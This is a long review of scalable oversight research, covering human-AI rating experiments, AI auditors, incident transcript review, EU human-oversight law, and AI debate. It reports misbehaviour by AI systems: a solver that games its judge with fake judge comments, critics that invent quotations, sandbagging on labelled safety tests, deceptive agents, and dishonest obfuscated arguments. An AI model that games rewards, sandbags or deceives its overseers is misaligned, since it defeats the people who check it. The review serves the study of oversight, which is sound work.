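Auditors have to catch errors that ordinary raters miss, and an AI assistant might help them do it. If a person and a model together judge better than either does alone, people could keep supervising models more capable than they are, and the help would improve as the models did.

### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first sandwiching experiment, in which non-experts work with a model with more knowledge than they have. Two groups of five people used an Anthropic chatbot, one to answer 100 exam questions from MMLU and the other to answer 100 questions about short stories of about 5,000 words. The second group had five minutes per question, though reading the story alone would take at least fifteen. Participants could ask the chatbot anything and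 restart the conversation at any time.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, voting together | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The pairs beat the model by about ten points on both tasks. Participants did this by turning questions they couldn't answer into smaller ones they could check. On the stories, they asked the chatbot for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. On the exams, they asked about each of the four options in its own conversation and watched for contradictions. They also learned to trust the chatbot's facts but not its arithmetic.

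The experiment was easier than real oversight, because participants saw the correct answer after each question. The feedback doesn't seem to have taught them much, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first half and the second. Bowman and colleagues also excluded the best participant in each group, who had scored 84 and 89 per cent unaided. These two did not fit the design because they had outscored the model, but they were also the people the chatbot was least likely to help.

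More worryingly, the assisted participants' combined vote was overconfident. On 84 of the exam questions it reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, but only 81 per cent of those answers were right. That is about 16 errors, when 99 per cent confidence implies about one. Some participants had accepted false statements from the chatbot because they sounded plausible.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI tried giving similar help to the people who rate answers for RLHF. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to read a question and an answer and point out errors in the answer. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they already knew about the bugs, they could easily tell which critiques had found them. OpenAI trained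 CriticGPT on these ratings.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. When the errors were ChatGPT's own rather than inserted, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63 per cent of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the gap arose mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and secondly because they were unfamiliar with some of the software libraries.

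CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, much more often than people did. A critic that makes more complaints will find more real bugs and invent more false ones, so the researchers added a way to adjust the balance. The program generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

reward + *k* × (number of passages criticised),

where the reward is the reward model's score for the critique. Raising *k* produces longer critiques, with more of both kinds of complaint. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training a model.

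People working with CriticGPT started from its comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often kept or deleted comments and less often added their own. The resulting reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and much more thorough than unaided people's. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's reviews but more than unaided people's. No setting of *k* gave CriticGPT alone as good a combination of thoroughness and accuracy. So people did improve the reviews, mainly by deleting bad comments.

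The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second rater saw the critique, and in 24 per cent of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because CriticGPT had picked out the answers in the first group. Experts also didn't confirm the problems, so in some of the 24 per cent, the second rater may have believed a problem that CriticGPT invented.

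### When the person makes the result worse

These experiments compared the pair with a model that people could still correct. Across a wider range of work, adding a person often lowers performance. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, corrected for small samples. On average, the pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, the second figure puts the pair's average at about the 41st percentile of the better party's scores.

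People working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One of the experiments shows this pattern clearly because it used the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
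| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. People who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones overruled it at the wrong times, and they would have done better by always accepting its answers.

Showing people the AI's reasons made no clear difference overall. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same studies, found that explanations were associated with gains when participants learned whether they had been right, and with losses when they did not. This is only suggestive, because the studies also differed in other ways, but people plausibly need to see some explanations fail before they can tell good ones from bad. People overseeing a system that knows more than they do will often not find out whether they were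 right.

Most of the AI systems in those experiments were simple classifiers from before the spread of chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI and found much the same result. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is less certain, since only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that had also tested the AI by itself. Pairs did better when they divided the work between them, though the data can't show that this was the cause. The review was itself done by people working with AI. AI agents found, selected and read the papers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

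Bowman's participants are an exception to the pattern. The model was better than they were on their own, but participants using the model outperformed the model alone, probably because they could question it and look things up in the story. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision.

### Doctors and successive models

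A person's contribution can also disappear as models improve. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores answers to health questions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them, while doctors writing without AI scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors' answers.

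The gap remained on a harder version of the test in 2026. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0.

OpenAI built these tests, and in the 2025 version GPT-4.1 scored the answers, including its own. The Decoder reports that its scores agreed with doctors' about as well as doctors agreed with one another, but that comparison would not reveal a preference for long, complete answers if the model and the doctors shared it. GPT-4.1 scored answers partly on completeness, and a busy doctor may leave out what a patient doesn't need. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* notes that physicians write the marking criteria. So doctors still set the standard, even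 though a model scores answers against it and other models meet it better than the doctors do.

### Different mistakes, and knowing whom to trust

For a pair to beat both of its members, each must be right on some questions that the other gets wrong. Shi and colleagues measured how often this happens on their safety questions, for the panels of raters and Sonnet:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
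|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would answer the first three groups of questions correctly, or 78.0 per cent of the total, compared with 65.3 per cent for Sonnet alone. Pairing Sonnet with a person was also more useful than pairing it with a second model would have been, because Google's Gemini tended to fail on the same questions.

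Nobody always knows whom to believe, of course. Exactly one of the two is right on 28.2 per cent of the questions. If a method picks the right one a fraction *q* of the time, its total accuracy is

49.8% + 28.2% × *q*.

This equals Sonnet's own score when *q* = 0.55, so a coin flip would do worse than ignoring the people. A method that was right 70 per cent of the time would score only 69.5.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, who argue that people remain by definition the source of information about human values, have proposed two ways to get such a gain, and Shi's team tried both. "Hybridisation" collects human and AI answers separately and then chooses between them. "Rater assistance" gives people AI help before they answer.

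The team's hybrids mostly relied on confidence, using the model's answer when its confidence was high and the people's answer otherwise. This works only if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right one had the higher stated confidence 73 per cent of the time. For agreement within the human panels, the figure was 64 per cent, where chance would give 50. The team tested 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the hybrids averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

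AI assistance reduced the differences that made human raters useful. In one version, raters saw Sonnet's three best answers in random order, each with a short argument and no indication of which it preferred. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| | No help | Three answers from Sonnet | Parts filled in by Gemini |
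|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly moved, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. An overseer who looked only at the top row would have missed this. In one set of questions about lying models, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its three answers was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time. Accuracy at recognising unsafe plans by AI agents also fell, from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 per cent with Sonnet's help and 84.9 per cent with Gemini's. The researchers did not randomise the comparison, so differences between the groups of raters may account for some of these changes, but the falls were similar with both kinds of help.

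Showing reviewers evidence without the model's verdict may work better. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments, which Shi and colleagues cite, raters relied on AI help more sensibly when they saw only search results and evidence. Bowman's participants did much the same when they asked for quotations. Unlike a verdict alone, a quotation gives readers something to check if they have the story. Shi's team also suggests asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice.

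### METR's AI readers

In August 2026, three investigators had to rely on AI help because they had too much to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining an incident involving the company's agents. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than thirty working years to read them all.

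The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which often managed teams of other copies of itself. They ran twelve searches, each for one kind of behaviour. In each search, the model went through every transcript, listed the relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the top-rated passages and a random sample, and wrote a report. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and the investigators could process up to 400 million tokens a minute.

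The AI readers made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for deception missed an entire kind of misconduct, and a later search for it found at least 96 cases. When AI readers tried to find the authors of 15 messages in an early set of transcripts, they found three, while a more careful search by OpenAI found six. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Its account of one plainly deceptive act was too mild, but a second AI reader reviewing that account flagged it as possibly too harsh.

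METR could check some of this work well. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so AI agents wrote a program to estimate it from the times that did appear. The investigators hid known times one by one and compared them with the estimates. In about 139,000 tests, the typical error was 12 seconds. These tests were easier than estimating the missing times, because known times tend to cluster, so the investigators also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

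No similar test existed for questions such as how deceptive an agent had been. For these, the investigators read selected passages themselves, along with some random ones, but the passages were hard to follow out of context. The AI readers' reports totaled well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had no time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches. They also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, had misled them, although they did not catch it lying.

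METR thinks a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But nobody had that much time, so the realistic alternative was to read a small sample and know much less about the rest.

### What an AI auditor misses

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested several models on older transcripts that METR's reviewers had labelled by hand. When set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of innocent transcripts, the best caught nearly all the cases of cheating on a task and around 80 per cent of the cases of sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability).

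Whether this is good enough depends on how rare the misconduct is. If 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, the auditor will flag 80 of them, along with 4,995 innocent ones. A person would have to read about 63 flagged transcripts to find each real case, and would never see the other 20 cases. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are unsuitable where it is vital to catch nearly everything.

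The same auditor is much more useful for estimating how common sandbagging is. If it flags a share *f* of all transcripts, the true share is about

(*f* − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05),

so a flag rate of 11 per cent would mean that about 8 per cent contain sandbagging. This assumes that the error rates are the same on new transcripts as on the labelled ones, which somebody would need to check by labelling a fresh sample.

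### Answers that come with a test

An AI reader would be easier to trust if people could test what it reported. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan to train such a model by Transluce, an organisation that studies how AI systems behave. A user would ask a question about another model in ordinary language. Transluce's model would turn the question into a short computer program, find data that answer the question, and return both the program and the data so that a person could run the program.

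To test for sandbagging, the program might generate 20 tasks of one kind and give each to the model being tested twice, once labeled as a safety test and once without the label. An AI judge rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10. If the replies without the label average more than 1.5 points higher, the program reports sandbagging on that kind of task. The oversight model may have to search for a long time to find such a kind of task, but checking one it proposes takes only one run of the program.

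Transluce plans to train the model on a very large number of such programs by having it predict some of their outputs from others. Running a program gives the correct output, so the training would not depend on human raters and their mistakes. Steinhardt says such training data can never be "wrong".

This is true of the outputs, but someone still has to decide whether the program tests for the right thing. A model that recognised safety tests without the label would hide its ability in both conditions and show no gap. The score in this example also comes from another AI model, which may have its own biases. The plan would make checking much easier, but people would still have to set the standard, and they could set it badly. It was still a plan in July 2026, so there is no evidence yet that it works.

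### The EU's requirement for human oversight

European law will soon require people to oversee many AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

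The EU has delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The experiments suggest that giving people the power to overrule a system often won't make oversight effective. The people judging hotel reviews had that power, and they made the results worse when they used it. Warning people about automation bias may not be enough either, since Shi's raters followed Sonnet's mistakes even though the researchers had shuffled its answers and hidden its confidence. However, Article 14 is meant to prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it doesn't require the overseer to be more accurate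 than the system on average. Someone who is worse than the system at routine cases may still notice an obvious breakdown and stop it.

To test whether its overseers are effective, a provider could borrow from CriticGPT's design. It would mix cases with known errors into the ordinary work and count how many the overseers corrected with and without seeing the system's recommendation. In Shi's data, the correction rate was 21 per cent with Sonnet's help and 37 per cent without it. Overall accuracy was almost the same, so a provider that measured only accuracy would have missed the difference.

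For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This should help if they judge the images independently. If both start from the system's suggested match, the second opinion may add little because both people may be deferring to the system.

Some AI agents will act too quickly for anyone to approve each step. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering every agent to a legally responsible person and attaching rules to it that a computer evaluates each time the agent acts. People would then make their judgements when they wrote the rules, and would have to foresee where the rules might fail.

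## Debate between AIs before a weaker judge

People who can't foresee where an AI system will fail could reward a second system for exposing the failure. This is the idea behind debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person then decides which of them said the most that was true and useful. One system's win is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning. The debates are only for training, so somebody who asks a question later gets just the answer that the system would have opened with.

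"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two systems debating where someone should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows only the line of argument on which the systems disagree, whereas a full comparison would also cover prices, beaches and the weather in February. It ends when one system has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. If the first system switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, it loses, because it has conceded that its first answer was worse than Bali. Two strong Go programs can debate a move in a similar way, by playing the game on from it.

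Debate could also help with a story that the judge cannot read. Suppose the question is whether a character called Marta knows that a letter is forged when she gives it to a magistrate. System A answers that she doesn't, and system B that she does. Both can quote from the story, and a program confirms that each quotation is genuine. B quotes "It was not her brother's seal" and argues that Marta has recognised the forgery. A judge who heard only B would probably agree. A accepts the quotation but gives the sentence before it: "The magistrate held the letter to the lamp, and now she saw it." The judge then has to decide only whether Marta noticed the seal before she gave the letter away, given that she "now" sees it when the magistrate already has the letter. The judge can settle that after reading nineteen words of the story. Checking B's quotation would not have exposed the trick, because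 the quotation was accurate, but A had a reason to look for the sentence that exposed it.

All this relies on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They don't prove it, and they leave the question of where it holds to experiments.

### What a limited judge can decide

They do prove how much debate could add to a judge's powers in principle. For this they replace the person with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. On its own, the program can answer the questions in a class called P. If one system offers it an answer with evidence, it can also deal with NP, the class of questions whose answers are quick to check but may be hard to find. A second system that can object extends the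 range again. The first system then wins if

there is a statement *x* such that, for every reply *y*, the judge accepts *x*.

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially too, and both systems play perfectly, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of moves and counting an enormous collection of things.

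Suppose A claims that there are 82,026 primes below 2²⁰ (1,048,576), when there are 82,025. A must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to the total. If they do, at least one of them must be wrong, and B says which. A then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After twenty splits a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Doubling the range adds only one split, so three hundred splits would be enough for the primes below 2³⁰⁰, a 91-digit number, though nobody could count those primes one by one.

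The judge has so little to do because B finds which half is wrong, which requires knowing the true counts. The proof makes this possible by giving both systems unlimited computing power, and it assumes the judge never gets the last small step wrong. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and list reasons why people might fall short of the ideal judge, including that they tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

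### The first experiments

Language models could not yet hold a useful debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debates, two programs that could see the whole picture took turns revealing a pixel, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge then chose the correct digit for 88.9 per cent of the pictures. This fell to 74.4 per cent if the second program didn't have to name its digit at the start, because it could switch digits during the debate.

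Later experiments mostly used a text hidden from the judge and compared debate with a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested both formats with people and with AI systems as speakers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. The table shows how often the human judges were right.

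| Who argued, and about what | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People, hidden text | 84% | 74% |
| AI, hidden text | 78% | 80% |
| AI, claims about COVID-19 | 70.1% | 60.0% |

The second row looks bad for debate mainly because the models of 2023 argued poorly for wrong answers, so judges could tell when the single AI adviser was wrong. The adviser's advantage goes away as models become more persuasive. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges started at 63.2 per cent before the debates and 61.4 per cent before talking to an adviser. Judges with mainstream beliefs fell the most after talking to the adviser, from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent.

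Two experiments from 2024 seemed to disagree about whether debate helps a weaker judge. Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models did help, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did not reliably do better with debate than when they answered the question alone. According to Carro and colleagues, the main difference is that Khan's judges could not see the text, while Kenton's could see everything the debaters saw. So when the text is hidden, some of the gain probably comes from the debaters' quotations, which contain information the judge could not have worked out by thinking. A supervisor who can see all the evidence but can't follow it may gain much less from debate.

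### Judges who already hold a belief

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported an experiment in which the judges could start with false beliefs about the topic. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. About half of the participants held a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each person chose the statement that seemed true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and then chose again.

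Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while people who questioned a single adviser did not improve. This is encouraging, but judging from the percentages, only 92 people took part in the debate condition, and 53 of them ended up right. A group that size guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in eleven. Because the group started below 50 per cent, a debate that confused everyone into guessing at random would have raised their accuracy by nearly nine points.

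A second set of participants, who read a debate before discussing it in small groups, strengthens the evidence. Their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent after they read the debate, but the discussion brought no further improvement. Across both sets, 61.3 per cent of the answers were right, which is hard to explain by guessing. Combining people's separate answers worked better than discussion. When Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Confidence also helped identify which individual answers were right. Answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, though only about a quarter of the answers met that threshold.

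Some participants read a debate on one question and then answered a related one. For instance, they might read about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s and then be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Their accuracy rose from 50.6 per cent before the debate to 58.4 per cent after it, which is not a statistically significant gain. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit transfers, because the final score was almost the same as for people who answered the debated question. But the margin of error on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the experiment is too small to show whether people learned anything they could use elsewhere.

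The results for AI judges were mixed. The table covers models that had no special instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically clear. Every model in the table was more accurate before the debate than people were after it. The study's title makes this easy to miss, because it says that people correct their judgements through debate and weaker AI models do not. The models' training data probably included the facts, which left them little room to improve.

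To get judges that were wrong more often, the researchers wrote a false belief into the judge's instructions. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. These results are hard to interpret, because a model that sticks to the false belief may just be following its instructions. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no specialists in the relevant fields checked them.

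Discussion among AI judges worked better when their opinions were more independent. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer during discussion 16.5 per cent of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority adopted it only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 11.1 per cent of the time, and those in a mistaken minority adopted it 27.8 per cent of the time. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

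### Rewards from a debate

These experiments tested judges, but debate is meant to train the systems that argue. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, measured whether debate makes a weak judge's labels more accurate, so that they could serve as rewards in training, but it did not train a model on them.

A strong model, the proposer, proposed a solution to either a competitive programming problem or a puzzle that requires inferring a rule from examples. The same model, acting as the critic, said whether it agreed, and the two argued. The critic could agree, so neither side had to defend something it thought was false. A weaker model then labelled the solution right or wrong. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

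The study scores the labels by macro-F1. For each label, right or wrong,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 70 per cent accurate. Its F1 is 0.82 for "right" but 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41. This suits the purpose, because a judge that approves everything is useless as a source of rewards.

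| Strong model | Judge | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

The third gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the three pairs that benefited, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

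The critics in those pairs were better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked the critics' claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge also stopped checking. When only the proposer argued, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts. With a critic present, it did so in 16 to 31 per cent and otherwise mostly summarised what the critic had said. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but anyone planning to use debate could first test whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The gap between the systems also matters, because in other experiments debate succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

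The replies after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference. That doesn't fit well with the theory that every reply narrows the dispute until the judge can settle it. On these tasks, nearly all the benefit came from a single independent review, which is what CriticGPT gave human reviewers.

### Training on debates

In August 2026, Google DeepMind trained a model this way. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class that learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge replaces human raters. The same model learned both roles, solver and critic. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers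 used the true answers only to measure the model's performance.

The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent without a critic. It reached 74.7 per cent with a critic and 77.3 per cent with rewards based on the true answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45 per cent of the accuracy lost by relying on the weak judge.

The two-point gain is small, and what happened after accuracy peaked matters more. Without a critic, accuracy fell as training went on, while the judge's approval kept rising. The solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions. By 30 per cent through training, about nine in ten solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters a lot because in real use nobody would have the true answers, so nobody would know when to stop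 training.

But the critic cheated too. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because length impressed the judge. The researchers had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer, which also limits what an honest critic can explain. They think that without a restriction like this, debate training will by default produce critics that exploit the judge. Even with the cap, a critic facing a deliberately weakened judge invented quotations and wrote in capitals. Letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the judge's weakness, so later rounds may help more in training than they did in the May study.

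One side experiment is directly relevant to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The researchers rewarded one critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whichever side that favoured. It improved slowly, while another critic, which only had to say whether a solution was right, learned to do so accurately. Being able to identify the right answer was evidently not enough to convince the judge, or at least this judge.

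### Flaws that neither side can find

A better judge would fix only some of these problems. In the prime-counting debate, B could tell which half of the range A had lied about, but B can't always find the mistake. When Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often make a long argument with a fatal mistake that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020).

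Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number far too large to factor by trying primes in turn. A quick test shows that it is a product of smaller primes without finding any of them. A dishonest debater can still argue that it has no such factors, by claiming there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would need to know roughly where a factor lies to say which. The dishonest debater can then split either range again, and the honest debater still can't say which claim is false.

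Suppose an argument splits in two ten times, giving 1,024 final steps, one of which is false. If the honest side can only guess at each split, the debate will reach the false step in one of every 1,024 attempts on average. In the rest, the judge examines a true step and the dishonest side wins.

Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could learn to distrust this argument, because it looks nothing like an honest proof. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. To build one, a debater picks a claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to argue for almost anything. As far as Barnes and Christiano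 could tell, this method worked for every physics question they had been studying.

The judge can't simply reject long arguments in which every step has to hold, because many honest arguments take this form. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one side says it is sound, the other says it must contain a mistake, and nearly every step the judge looks at is true. An expert may also have good reason to be 90 per cent sure of something without being able to write an argument for it that a layperson could check.

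### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest side no longer needs exponential computing power. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large computer program, they would have to document how and why every part of it works.

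*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments that split into smaller ones, but no longer requires the honest side to find the mistake. One system, the prover, divides its claim into a few subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim in turn. In the last round, a human decides whether the remaining claim is true. The prover earns a reward in proportion to how far off the estimator was, but is penalised if it named the wrong direction.

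Say the prover makes ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator can give each a probability of 90 per cent and add that one of the ten is certainly false, so the argument as a whole fails. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 90 per cent is too low, it will be right nine times in ten and gain 0.1 each time, but lose 0.9 the tenth time. Its average gain is

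0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

So the estimator can defeat the argument without ever finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works in general. Against any dishonest prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average winnings close to zero, and it needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. (The bound on that extra computing power grows roughly eightfold with every additional subclaim per round, so the prover can make only a few at a time.)

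They also prove that an honest prover can always secure a minimum reward, whatever the estimator does. An estimator that gives false probabilities must at some point contradict itself or the human judge, and the stakes rise each round, so being caught late costs it more than it gained before. But this second result needs two assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim in its own argument correctly, and the argument must be stable. If every subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, stability means that

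chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

for some modest number ρ.

Their example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. If each favourable study has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100, and a 1 per cent doubt about each step could be enough to discredit the whole proof. Unstable arguments also take more debates to train on, because the number needed for a useful signal grows with ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds. Over five rounds, that is on the order of a thousand debates for the drug claim and ten billion for the proof.

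When a true answer has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them. This is the safer mistake, but it makes debate useless for such questions. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a plain-language account of the method, Barnes praised the mathematics but said the method does not solve the original physics examples. Barnes thought the difficulty had always been accepting honest arguments that resemble obfuscated ones, since anyone can be safe by refusing both. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that nobody knows how many real questions have stable arguments. Enough independent pieces of evidence will always produce a stable argument, but the judge has to know that they are independent. Irving added that the two systems must have similar knowledge, for instance by being copies of one model, because a prover that knows more could mislead the estimator.

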